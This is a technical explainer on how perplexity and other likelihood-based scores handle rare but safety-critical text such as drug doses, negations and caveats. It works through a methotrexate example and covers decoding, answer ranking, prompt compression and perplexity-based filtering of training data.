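# How likelihood-based scores treat rare but safety-critical content in language model outputs

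## What a likelihood score measures, with a worked example

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A chatbot writes by repeatedly using these probabilities to pick the next token. Engineers also use them to choose training documents, rank candidate answers, shorten long prompts and flag answers that may be wrong. A likelihood score is any score calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of a text.

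Such a score measures how expected a text is. Some of the words on which a reader's safety depends are not very expected, so a procedure that keeps or drops text by likelihood may lose them. Whether it does varies with the procedure and with the words. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about an arthritis drug and gets this answer:

> Adults with rheumatoid arthritis often take 15 mg of methotrexate once a week, with folic acid on a different day. Do not take methotrexate every day, even if your joints hurt. Ask a doctor first if you have liver disease.

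The answer contains a dose (15 mg), a negation ("do not") and a caveat (the last sentence). If "15" were changed to "150", the reader would take ten times too much. If "not" were deleted, readers following the answer would take a weekly drug daily, an error that has killed patients. If the caveat were deleted, the rest would still be true, but a reader with liver disease would lose the one sentence that applied to them. The first two sentences are about 40 tokens long and the caveat about 10. The worked cases below use these lengths, with invented probabilities to keep the arithmetic simple.

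### From token probabilities to perplexity

Call the question $x$ and the tokens of the answer $y_1, \dots, y_L$. The model gives each token a probability $P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the answer that came before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so in practice people add logarithms:

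$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can compute a likelihood score for any text, whether or not the model wrote it. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge in training data shows up in a model's outputs, joins a question and a given answer into one sequence and reads off the probability of each answer token.

The negative logarithm of one token's probability is its surprisal, or self-information:

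$$s_t = -\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Surprisal calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A token with probability 0.95 has a surprisal of 0.05 nats, one with probability 0.30 has 1.2, and one with probability 0.02 has 3.9. Some papers use base 2 and report bits; one nat is 1.44 bits.

Because the sum keeps falling as a text gets longer, most applications divide it by the number of tokens. That gives the average log-probability, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, as Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out:

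$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = \exp(-\bar{\ell})$$

A high average means a low perplexity. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) explains that a perplexity of $k$ means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among $k$ tokens. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a coin flip at every token. The value depends on the tokeniser (the component that cuts text into tokens), the vocabulary and the subject matter, so perplexities are only comparable when these are the same.

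Dividing by length has a cost. *MARS* (2024), which proposes a different scoring rule, notes that the length-normalised score is no longer a true probability and that it gives every token the same weight, $1/L$. In the methotrexate answer, "15" weighs exactly as much as "on". (Weighted alternatives exist, and they come up with the methods for flagging doubtful answers.)

A probability of 0.30 for the token "15" does not mean the model estimates a 30% chance that 15 mg is correct. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that token probabilities describe wording, and that they match the probabilities of events in the world only under conditions that rarely hold. One of their reasons is that probability splits between paraphrases. A model asked about a coin toss may put some probability on "heads" and some on "the coin landed on heads", and a dose can likewise start with "15",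 "fifteen" or "between". A low probability can therefore mean that the model is ignorant or that there were several good ways to phrase the answer. Training also affects the probabilities, because the first stage fits the model to text people have written, while later stages push it towards whatever response scores best. If a coin favours heads, a model fitted to records of its tosses should output "heads" as often as the coin lands that way, but a model rewarded for correct guesses should output "heads" every time.

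### Frequency, predictability and harm

A word's overall frequency and its predictability in context are different properties, and neither determines how much harm losing the word would cause.

Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, separate frequency from predictability with a sentence that begins "The soup was seasoned with". By a standard word count, "salt" makes up about one word in 25,000 of English text, and "coriander" about one in a million. In this sentence, the language model they used gives "salt" a probability of roughly 1 in 8 and "coriander" roughly 1 in 380. The context makes both words about 3,000 times likelier than their general frequency would suggest. (The multiple depends heavily on where the frequency estimate comes from, which is the paper's main complaint about current practice.)

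So a word's overall frequency doesn't determine how predictable it is in a given sentence. *From Exposure to Expectation* (Portillo López, 2026) compared the two properties for 225 Spanish nouns in three language models. The rank correlation between a noun's frequency in speech to children and its surprisal was between -0.20 and -0.38, which means that frequent nouns tended to be more predictable, but the relationship was weak. In the methotrexate answer, the drug's name is a rare word, but the context makes it easy to predict by its second appearance. "Not" is one of the most common words in English, and its probability still depends on whether the preceding words suggest a prohibition.

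A likelihood score directly measures how predictable text is to a model. Frequency affects the score indirectly, through training, because a model with little context predicts what appeared most often in its training data. This link between frequency and likelihood is weaker in chatbots than in models that have completed only the first stage of training. Hopton and colleagues note that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, shifts its probabilities away from raw corpus frequency.

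The formulas contain no term for harm, so anyone who wants a score to reflect it has to add it. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this for radio instructions to pilots. They asked 40 air traffic controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss or misread each type of information. Callsigns, runways and altitudes received a weight of 1.0, speeds and radio frequencies 0.4, and the name of the control unit to contact 0.2. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sets weights for medical advice by hand, giving 3.0 to a number with a dose unit and 1.5 to an expression such as "twice daily", with a warning that these are not calibrated estimates of clinical risk. For methotrexate the order looks wrong, since taking a weekly dose every day means taking seven times the intended amount. The harm a word can do depends on the drug and the patient as well as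 on the type of word.

More important information can even appear less often in text. *LABEL* (2026), a study of drug knowledge, found that general prose covers drugs' benefits better than their safety. Official US Food and Drug Administration drug labels, which have to document both, show no such gap. As a check on the method, the researchers compared two kinds of fact about benefits. Wikipedia mentioned 57.33% of one kind and 56.10% of the other, so the matching procedure does not seem to create gaps by itself. If a model learns mostly from general prose, its training data may contain fewer warnings.

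### Dilution: a wrong dose in a fluent answer

Take the 40-token version of the answer, without the caveat. Suppose that the 39 tokens other than the dose average -0.5 nats, that the correct dose has probability 0.30 and that a wrong one has 0.02. The model finds the correct dose fifteen times likelier, which sounds like a strong signal. Here is what becomes of it:

$$\frac{39(-0.5) + \ln 0.30}{40} = -0.52, \qquad \frac{39(-0.5) + \ln 0.02}{40} = -0.59$$

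The average log-likelihood per token differs by 0.07, which corresponds to perplexities of 1.68 and 1.80. In a 400-token answer, the difference in the average would be 0.007.

If two answers differ only in the dose, the correct one still scores higher. But a difference in style can reverse the ranking. Suppose three ordinary words in the correct answer are slightly unusual choices, each with a log-probability of -1.5 instead of -0.5. Together they lower its score by 3.0 nats, more than the 2.7 nats that separate the two doses, so the answer with the wrong dose scores higher.

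Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a strong version of this for a broad class of transformers, the design behind most current language models. In their copying task, the model has to repeat a string of zeros and ones. If a model can copy some endlessly long string with complete certainty, there must also be strings that it copies wrongly while its average surprisal on them shrinks towards zero. They tested this on a string of zeros and a string that differed only in its last bit, using a small model trained for the task and Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. As the strings got longer, the chance of copying the differing bit correctly collapsed and the two strings' perplexities converged, although the Gemma results were noisy.

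The effect also appears in ordinary evaluation. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), perplexity on long documents is a poor guide to how well models understand them, but LongPPL, a variant that counts only the tokens whose prediction depends on distant context, does track understanding. Even when an average changes, it may not show why. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) examined small models whose weights had been stored in fewer bits to save memory. Perplexity rose steadily with the damage, but it could not show that the models had lost the ability to define rare words.

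### Penalty: a caveat that lowers the score

Now put the caveat back. Let the 40 tokens of the answer average -0.5 and the 10 tokens of the caveat average -2.0:

$$\frac{40(-0.5) + 10(-2.0)}{50} = -0.8$$

Adding the warning raises the answer's perplexity from 1.65 to 2.23. A filter that discards everything above 2.0 would keep the answer without its warning and throw out the complete one.

This happens only when the caveat is less predictable than the text around it. A stock phrase that is common in training data might average -0.3 per token, and adding ten such tokens would raise the answer's average to -0.46 and lower its perplexity to 1.58. Averaging therefore penalises specific, unusual warnings relative to boilerplate. The effect is again smaller in longer answers. Adding the -2.0 caveat to a 400-token answer raises perplexity only from 1.65 to 1.71.

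Boilerplate loses its advantage when the score is the sum instead of the average, because every additional token lowers the total. The stock phrase lowers it by 3 nats and the specific warning by 20.

### Absence: a caveat that was never there

A likelihood score adds up terms only for the tokens that are present, so if the answer ends after "even if your joints hurt", the missing caveat adds no penalty of its own. The omission affects the score at most indirectly, through the probability the model assigns to the marker that ends the text. That probability is lower if the model rated the answer as likely to continue. At a probability of 0.2, the marker adds a penalty of 1.6 nats, or 0.04 in the average, compared with 20 nats for including the specific caveat.

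Machine translation gives the most extreme demonstration. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search guaranteed to find the translation with the highest total log-probability and used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. For 51.8% of them, the highest-scoring translation was empty. The usual approximate search never returned an empty translation, because it failed to find the outputs that the model scored highest. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) explains that the probability of a full-length translation is a product of many more factors than that of a short one.

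Dividing the score by length partly fixes this. Stahlberg and Byrne found that it brought translations back to about the right length, but the best-scoring ones were still slightly worse than those from ordinary approximate search. They concluded that the underlying fault remained. A length correction does not account for what a text should contain.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, repeated the exercise on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. The empty answer was the most probable one for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions, compared with 16% and 7.7% for two versions trained to follow instructions. Chatbots do not normally search for their single most probable output, so these numbers describe the score and not what users see. Their explanation is that when there are very many good ways to write something, the probability is divided among them and each gets a small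 part, while there is only one way to write nothing. The same reasoning applies to caveats, because a warning about liver disease can be worded in dozens of ways but left out in only one.

### Which end of the scale a method keeps

Likelihood-based methods differ in whether they keep likely or unlikely text. Filters for training data commonly keep documents with low perplexity, which means high average likelihood per token, and rankers pick the answer with the highest total or average likelihood score. Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text, also tends to favor likely tokens. Two common truncation rules are top-k, which allows only the k likeliest tokens, and top-p, which allows the likeliest tokens up to a set share of the total probability. Both cut off the tail of the distribution, as Yoshida and colleagues note, so a token in the tail cannot appear in the output.

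Compressors shorten a text by deleting what a model could have guessed, on the theory that predictable words are redundant. One rule tested in *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (Zou, Tong and Li, 2026) deletes the tokens with the lowest surprisal first. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), a survey of such methods, points out that what matters is how much a deletion will hurt the eventual answer. Nobody can compute that in advance, so surprisal serves as an easily computed substitute. *The Perplexity Paradox* (Johnson, 2026) also distinguishes predictability from importance to the task. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a harmful deletion, in which an ordinary small model used to shorten a worked maths solution removed the 3 from "1/3".

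In the methotrexate answer, suppose that "not" has a probability of 0.95 once the model has written "Do". A decoder will nearly always write it, but a compressor that deletes low-surprisal tokens will remove it among the first. The unusual caveat lowers the answer's score in a ranker, but the same compressor tends to keep it. Zou and colleagues tested a compressor that uses general word frequency instead. It always keeps numerals and otherwise deletes words at random within broad frequency classes, so it would keep "15" but could delete "not".

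The table gives the direction for each task and the losses to expect from the arithmetic alone.

| Task | What the method keeps or picks out | Content at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data | Usually documents with low perplexity | Unusual warnings, technical wording |
| Decoding | Probable tokens; truncation removes the tail | Rare exact values, uncommon hedges |
| Ranking finished answers | The highest total or average | Specific caveats; nothing counts against an omission |
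| Shortening prompts and reasoning | Surprising tokens | Predictable negations, familiar numbers |
| Flagging doubtful answers | Answers with low scores, for review | A wrong dose in a fluent answer, which goes unflagged |
| Automated grading | No fixed direction; depends on the grader | Hedges, if the grader favours confident wording |

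## Which safety-critical words models find improbable

Existing measurements suggest that language models do not assign low probability to all safety-critical words. This is to be expected, because negations and hedges are among the most common words in English and refusals mostly use stock phrases, although drug names and exact doses are rare. The measurements are incomplete, partly because commercial models are hard to inspect. When *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) examined OpenAI's and DeepSeek's services, these revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so outsiders could not look up the probability of any token ranked lower.

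### Rare sentences and rare words

*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) claims that models underestimate the probability of rare text. A sentence that people seldom write should have a low probability, so the model makes this error only if it assigns a probability below the true value.

Nobody knows the true value for English, so LeBrun and colleagues built a language for which they did. They trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated whatever it generated as the target language. This generator gives every sentence $x$ an exact probability $p_L(x)$. They then trained new models on a million of its sentences and compared each new model's probability, $p_M(x)$, with the true one:

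$$\text{error}(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_L(x)$$

On 500,000 fresh sentences, the error was mostly negative and grew as the sentences got rarer. Any imperfect model has a negative average error over sentences from the target language, so the growth with rarity is the more informative result. Some of that growth may come from length, since long sentences are rarer and accumulate more error.

As the models trained on 30 million sentences, their error fell at first and then levelled off without disappearing. The missing probability had gone to garbled text rather than to common sentences. LeBrun and colleagues produced the garbled text by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens in each test sentence up to 30 times. A ranker that compares an unusual warning with a stock sentence would therefore score the warning lower both because it is rare and because the model underestimates its probability.

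It is unclear how far these findings carry over to current chatbots. The models were small, and LeBrun and colleagues note that their artificial language probably has less structure than a real one. They also scored whole sentences, so their results don't show how models score caveats or doses specifically.

In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) changed individual words instead. They took pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and regenerated them with increasingly rare nouns, verbs and adjectives, keeping the function words the same. One of the rarest pairs is "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" and the ungrammatical "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman".

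In the seven base models, which had no later training as chatbots, the grammatical sentence's log-probability per word fell by an average of 2.58 between the most common and the rarest vocabulary. If the logarithms are natural, that makes each word about 13 times less likely. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 76% to 79% of pairs with the most common vocabulary, and this accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points with the rarest, because rare words lowered the scores of both sentences by similar amounts. Likelihood scores therefore remain mostly reliable for comparing two texts that contain the same rare word, but are much less reliable when only one of the texts contains it.

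The exceptions matter more for doses, because judging whether 15 mg is sensible also depends on knowing one particular word, the name of the drug. Rejecting "lolled" requires knowing that nobody can loll a person, and on pairs of this type accuracy fell by 14 points. Some of the difficulty lies in the sentences themselves, since native speakers given the rarest words answered "cannot decide" about a third of the time on the sentence types where models got worse. White and Arase tested only grammar, not doses.

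### Drug names and doses

Many drug names rarely appear in general text. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a dataset with a rule for discarding names that were missing from every corpus behind a standard word-frequency tool. But drug names are more predictable than their rarity suggests, because their endings follow a system. For example, a name ending in "-cillin" belongs to an antibiotic related to penicillin.

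In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much models rely on these endings. For each of 653 real drugs, they asked a model to pick the right definition from four options. They repeated the question with a made-up stem ("dimicillin"), a made-up ending, or both. For 384 drugs, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, did not reliably give the right definition a probability more than 0.1 higher with the real name than with a nonsense name. For 120 drugs, most of the effect came from the ending, and for 115 it came from the full name. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, did better but relied on the ending for 206 drugs.

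These figures concern the text that follows a name, not the probability of the name itself. They still matter for safety because, after a rare name, a model may assign high probability to a statement that is generally true of the drug class but wrong for that drug. Mo and colleagues checked 70 answers in which models had treated an invented drug as real, and almost 79% contained facts they could trace to an actual drug.

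The evidence for doses is only indirect. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how models express doubt in words, cites a study which found that small and round numbers are the most common in British English. With little other context, a model would presumably assign a higher probability to 10 mg than to 17.5 mg. Context can easily outweigh this, and a number already stated in the prompt, as in many maths problems, may be easy to predict.

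### Negations and hedges

The probability of "not" in a warning depends on the words before it. Standard tests of negation measure how "not" affects the prediction of the next word. *What BERT is not* (2019), for example, compared what models predict after "A robin is a" and after "A robin is not a". Measurements of how likely a model is to write "not" itself seem to be scarce.

The evidence is better for hedges. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, studied two senses each of "may" and "must". "May" can hedge ("this may damage your liver") or give permission ("you may take it with food"), and "must" can state an obligation ("you must stop at once") or a guess ("you must be tired"). They put the same sentence after contexts that called for one sense or the other and measured the modal word's surprisal.

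The three larger models in the study assigned higher probability to "may" when it was a hedge and to "must" when it was an obligation, while four smaller models showed no clear preference. The larger models' pattern matches usage in mostly written American English, where "may" expresses possibility 83% of the time and "must" expresses obligation 84% of the time. Safety advice relies on these senses, so their frequency favours it here. The study covers only two words, though, and its largest model has 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

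Training data may explain why a model omits a hedge even when the words in it are common. Ulmer and colleagues counted uncertainty markers in news articles, research papers, Reddit comments and old books, and found that the mix differed between sources. They also examined 10,000 examples from each of four instruction-tuning datasets: Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. Expressions of confidence outnumbered expressions of doubt in all but Tülu 3.

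That count probably overstates the imbalance. The list of confident expressions includes "will", "fact" and "evidence", which often don't indicate how sure the writer is, and most markers were neutral or ambiguous in every dataset but Aya. Still, markers that were frequent in the four kinds of text also tended to be frequent in the answers of six commercial models, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. Ulmer and colleagues could not establish whether the models had trained on those texts.

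The prompt also affects whether models express uncertainty. The same review tested the six models on 250 trivia questions in different roles. When playing a citizen answering a monarch, the models almost always expressed some uncertainty. With a neutral prompt, most of them either expressed none or used only one form, words or percentages. The need to hedge was the same in both cases because the questions were the same.

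Mo and colleagues found a similar mismatch with drugs. The models expressed uncertainty slightly less often in answers that accepted an invented drug as real, where it was most needed, than in answers about real drugs. The rates were 1.8% versus 5.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, 27.1% versus 28.3% for OLMo 3, and 33.6% versus 41.9% for the medical model Meditron3.

### Refusals

Once a refusal has begun, the rest of it is easy to predict, so nearly all of its improbability sits in the first few tokens. Suppose a model begins a refusal with probability 0.02 and then gives each of the remaining 14 tokens a probability of 0.9:

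$$\frac{\ln 0.02 + 14 \ln 0.9}{15} = -0.36$$

A chatbot sampling from these probabilities would start to refuse only one time in fifty. An ordinary 40-token answer has an average log-probability of -0.5 per token and a total of -20. The refusal has a higher average and a total of -5.4, so a ranker using either score would pick the refusal over the ordinary answer.

The probability of the opening words depends on the prompt and on training. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) report in *Surface Form Competition* that models of the GPT-3 generation often gave "I don't know" a high probability, which pushed the right answer far down the list. Later training can raise or lower this probability. Rewarding a model for refusing a certain kind of request should make those refusals nearly certain, while rewarding helpful answers to other requests should make refusals of those rare. Developers usually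 add a penalty, mentioned by Wagner and Abend, for straying too far from the original model, and this limits both effects. In a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, cited by Ulmer and colleagues, ChatGPT misidentified 67% of news articles and never declined to answer.

### One caveat, many wordings

A model can be likely to give a caveat and still assign a low probability to every wording of it, because the probability is split between paraphrases. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. They asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option on the list was "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, and so can score "whirlpool bath" lower than "puddle", another of the options.

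Brand and generic drug names compete in the same way. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of chatbots' mental health advice, counted both kinds of name in the chatbots' responses. Of the responses that named sertraline in either form, 23.8% used the brand name Zoloft, alone or with the generic. For lisdexamfetamine, sold as Vyvanse, the brand-name share was 76.3%. Zoloft's share was 16.5% when a clinician asked and 35.3% when patients asked for themselves.

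Models have even more words to choose from when they hedge. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reported frequencies of 32.9% for "maybe", 8.2% for "perhaps" and 6.6% for "might" in worked maths solutions by four open models.

Suppose a model answering the methotrexate question has five ways to warn people with liver disease, each with probability 0.06, and one other ending, "Take it on the same day each week", with probability 0.25. The remaining 0.45 is spread over other endings. A program that picks the most likely ending will choose the same-day instruction. If it first adds up the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing, it will choose the warning, because 0.30 is more than 0.25.

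Holtzman and colleagues propose a different correction, which needs no list of wordings. It divides an ending's probability after the question, $x$, by its probability after a short generic prompt from the same domain:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. Suppose each caveat has probability 0.01 without the methotrexate question, and the plain ending has probability 0.20. The question then makes each caveat six times as likely, but the plain ending only 1.25 times as likely.

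| Score | One caveat | Plain ending | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the exact words | 0.06 | 0.25 | Plain ending |
| Sum over wordings with the same meaning | 0.30 | 0.25 | Caveat |
| Divided by the probability without the question | 6 | 1.25 | Caveat |

Both corrections have weaknesses. Summing over wordings requires deciding which ones are equivalent. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) grouped hedges using instructions that merge "may not have up-to-date information" with "may not have accurate information", though these warn of different problems. Wagner and Abend ask where "probably heads" belongs if the categories are heads and tails.

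The ratio is higher for specific warnings than for boilerplate such as "consult your doctor", which is about equally likely after any medical question and so scores close to 1. But the ratio can also be high for odd endings. An ending with probability 0.0012 after the question and 0.0001 without it would score 12, higher than the liver warning.

In Holtzman and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the ratio scored best or tied for best on most datasets at every model size. For the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a plausible continuation, it reached 53.5%, compared with 77.2% for the average log-probability. The researchers suggest that HellaSwag depends more on whether an ending makes sense by itself than on how well it fits the question.

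They also tried to show that competing wordings were the cause. Given "the bar closed because", the endings "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log-probabilities of about -16 and -20. When they reversed the order and measured the log-probability that the bar had closed given each ending, it was about -12 for both. This example supports their explanation, but the evidence from the full dataset is weaker. Reversing the order improved accuracy for plain probability in only four of eight model sizes, and slightly reduced it in the two largest.

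### Wording and belief

Even a perfect sum over a caveat's possible wordings would not show how confident a model is that the caveat is true. Wagner and Abend's 2026 ICML position paper gives an example in which two models are asked for a man's date of birth. Both give the same date, but one adds that it isn't sure. As with the coin, training for accuracy can push the date's probability close to 1 in both models, and the reader can see the doubt only in the hedge.

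A statement can also have a low probability because people usually leave it unsaid. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A precaution that every pharmacist takes for granted could be rare in writing for the same reason, and its low probability would not be evidence against it.

White and Arase found that a model's probabilities can differ greatly from its stated judgements after chatbot training. The base version of Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 77.4% of pairs, while the chatbot version did so in only 58.9%. But when asked to answer yes or no on whether each sentence was acceptable, the chatbot was right 88.3% of the time.

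Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state its probability in the answer, as "70%" or "probably", for example. They concede that stated probabilities often match actual accuracy poorly, but cite evidence that estimates from token probabilities match it even less well.

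## Filtering and selecting training data by likelihood

Most of the text used to train language models comes from the web, and a lot of it is useless, such as spam, navigation menus and lists of keywords, so developers filter it before training. One common method scores every document with a separate language model and discards those whose perplexity falls outside a chosen range. This method keeps or discards whole documents, so any warning or dose in a discarded document is removed with it.

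### How a perplexity filter works

The developer first needs a reference model to score the text. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux et al., 2019), a Facebook pipeline for cleaning the public web archive Common Crawl, trained one on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. These simple models predicted each token from the four before it, and a web page got a low perplexity if its wording resembled Wikipedia's. A developer can also train the reference model on a random sample of the corpus being filtered, so that a page scores well if it resembles the rest of the corpus. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim et al., 2025) did this with a model of 137 million parameters, as a baseline for its own filter. For fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model to a task, *SynthCoder* (Yu, Yan et al., 2025) scored programming examples with the same model it was about to fine-tune.

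The reference model then computes a perplexity for each document, or often for a smaller unit. CCNet scored paragraphs, and Seo and colleagues scored blocks of 512 tokens.

Finally, the developer chooses which range of perplexities to keep. CCNet split the text in each language into three equal parts, head, middle and tail, with the lowest perplexities in the head. Keeping only the low range selects text similar to the reference model's training data. The baseline in Seo and colleagues' study keeps the middle, discarding the blocks with the highest and lowest perplexities until half the corpus is left. SynthCoder removes 5% from each end, on the reasoning that the model has already learned the most predictable examples and that the least predictable ones contain more errors. A developer could also keep the high range, hoping to teach the model what it can't yet predict, but that range also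 contains much of the noise.

The choice of band affects which warnings a filter drops. A middle-band filter may drop a page of stock safety phrases because it is too predictable, and either a low-band or a middle-band filter may drop a page of unusual, specific warnings because it is too surprising. A single warning in a long document hardly changes the document's average score, so the documents most at risk of being dropped are those with unusual wording throughout.

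### What early filters put in the discard pile

Wenzek and colleagues found that CCNet's tail contained keyword lists but also valid text whose vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's, including chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. A forum where pharmacists discuss drug interactions would fit that description. They chose not to delete anything based on the score because some of the tail could be useful for specific applications. The score did work as a general measure of quality, since word representations trained on the English head got 77.9% on a standard test of analogies, compared with 62.0% for those trained on the tail.

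An earlier step in the same pipeline posed a more direct risk to dosing information. The program replaced all numbers with a placeholder before checking for duplicate paragraphs, so two paragraphs of dosing instructions that differed only in the dose would have counted as duplicates.

Filtering captions by likelihood can also remove exact values. In *POINTS*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a model that handles both images and text, keeping only the 20% of captioned images with the lowest perplexity. Their model did better with these million items than with a dataset five times larger. The fifth with the highest perplexity didn't differ in quality from the fifth they kept, but it often contained obscure facts such as the version numbers of games and the serial numbers of computers. Liu and colleagues considered these too rare and uninformative to be worth learning, which is reasonable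 for serial numbers. Doses are improbable for the same reason, since a model can't work out most of them from the surrounding words, but they are worth learning.

Likelihood filters can also let harmful text through. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) scored 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl by the CCNet method and split them into thirds by perplexity. The scores separated sexual content well: 0.42% of pages in the low-perplexity third contained at least three terms from a list of sexual words, compared with 3.11% in the high-perplexity third. Hate speech was more evenly spread. One detector flagged 5.77% of the low-perplexity pages and 5.66% of the high-perplexity ones, while two others flagged 3.47% against 5.09% and 6.19% against 8.26%. The detectors flagged different pages, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a filter of this kind would have let most hate speech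 through, since hateful text can be fluent.

Much of this describes past practice. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) lists perplexity scoring among the older methods and describes classifiers that learn to tell trusted text from ordinary web text as the most effective in practice.

### Word frequency and minority text

Seo and colleagues' own filter does without a reference model. It looks up how frequent each token is in the corpus and calculates two numbers for each block $d$, the mean of the log frequencies and the spread of the frequencies:

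$$\mu_d = \text{mean}\,[\log p(x_i)], \qquad \sigma_d = \text{std}\,[p(x_i)]$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is token $x_i$'s share of all tokens in the corpus. Ordinary prose mixes common function words such as "the" with rarer content words in fairly steady proportions, so most blocks have similar values. The filter discards the blocks farthest from the median on either number. Selecting 3 billion tokens took 15 minutes, compared with 216 hours of GPU time for the perplexity filter.

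To see what happens to a minority language, they mixed Chinese Wikipedia into an English corpus and marked the 10% of blocks with the most extreme means as outliers. When the Chinese text was 1% of the size of the English text, the filter marked nearly all of it. Once the Chinese text exceeded 20%, the filter marked it no more often than random selection would. The effect was weaker for Turkish. The filter marked 50% of the Turkish text at a relative size of 1%, 20% at a relative size of 20%, and 13% when the two corpora were equally large. A Turkish drug warning would therefore be much more likely to be removed from a corpus that contains little other Turkish text.

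Seo and colleagues defend this behaviour by arguing that a model can't learn a language from a handful of pages anyway. That may be true, but the argument is less convincing when the pages cover a specialist subject in a language the model already knows.

The closest thing to such a subject in their experiments is program code, which made up 13% of the corpus. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on halves of the corpus selected by different filters. In the scores below, 0 means no better than guessing and 100 means perfect. The symbolic tasks involve code-like patterns and arithmetic.

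| Filter | Average over all task categories | Symbolic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the corpus's basic cleaning | 5.78 | 13.22 |
| Perplexity, middle band | 8.22 | 7.91 |
| Word frequency | 9.20 | 11.13 |

Both filters raised the average score but lowered the symbolic score, and the perplexity filter lowered it much more. Most of that drop came from two tests. In one of them, closing brackets in the right order, the score fell from 13.00 to 0.60. So a filter can improve a model overall while removing most of what it needs for one skill, and the average won't show that loss.

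They also tested rare terminology directly by inserting made-up words such as "prosecromeda", each built from two very rare tokens, into 1,000 typical blocks. With up to six insertions, every block stayed within the middle half of the distribution. With eight insertions, 91% of blocks did, and with nine, 67% did. The title of a Wikipedia article appears on average 1.09 times per block in the article's text, so they conclude that the filter handles technical writing well.

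That seems right for an encyclopaedia article. A drug leaflet could be closer to the limit, because it may list a dozen interacting drugs in one paragraph. However, tokenisers often split a drug name into pieces that also occur in other words, and these pieces would be less rare than the tokens in the test. The test also started from blocks near the centre, and leaflets may not be near it. It covered only the frequency filter.

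### Whether to filter at all

If filters lose rare material, the simplest alternative is to train on everything. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) argues that this gives the best model if there is enough computing power.

Researchers drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them. On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions, none of which used perplexity. The loosest filter required at least two occurrences of common words such as "the" or "of", so it could remove a bare table of doses. It left about half the text. The strictest, a widely used pipeline called DCLM-Baseline, left 2.1%. The smallest model did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text, however long it trained. But models with at least 330 million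 parameters did best on the raw text after enough passes through it.

The amount of training needed for raw text to beat filtered text grows quickly with the size of the sample. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before raw text beat RefinedWeb, one of the filtered versions, but about ten passes through the 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that, for a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, raw text would win at around 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. They put the largest training runs as of 2025 near 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, about 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10<sup>29</sup> by 2030. Their estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, since the samples were more than 20,000 times smaller than the full crawl.

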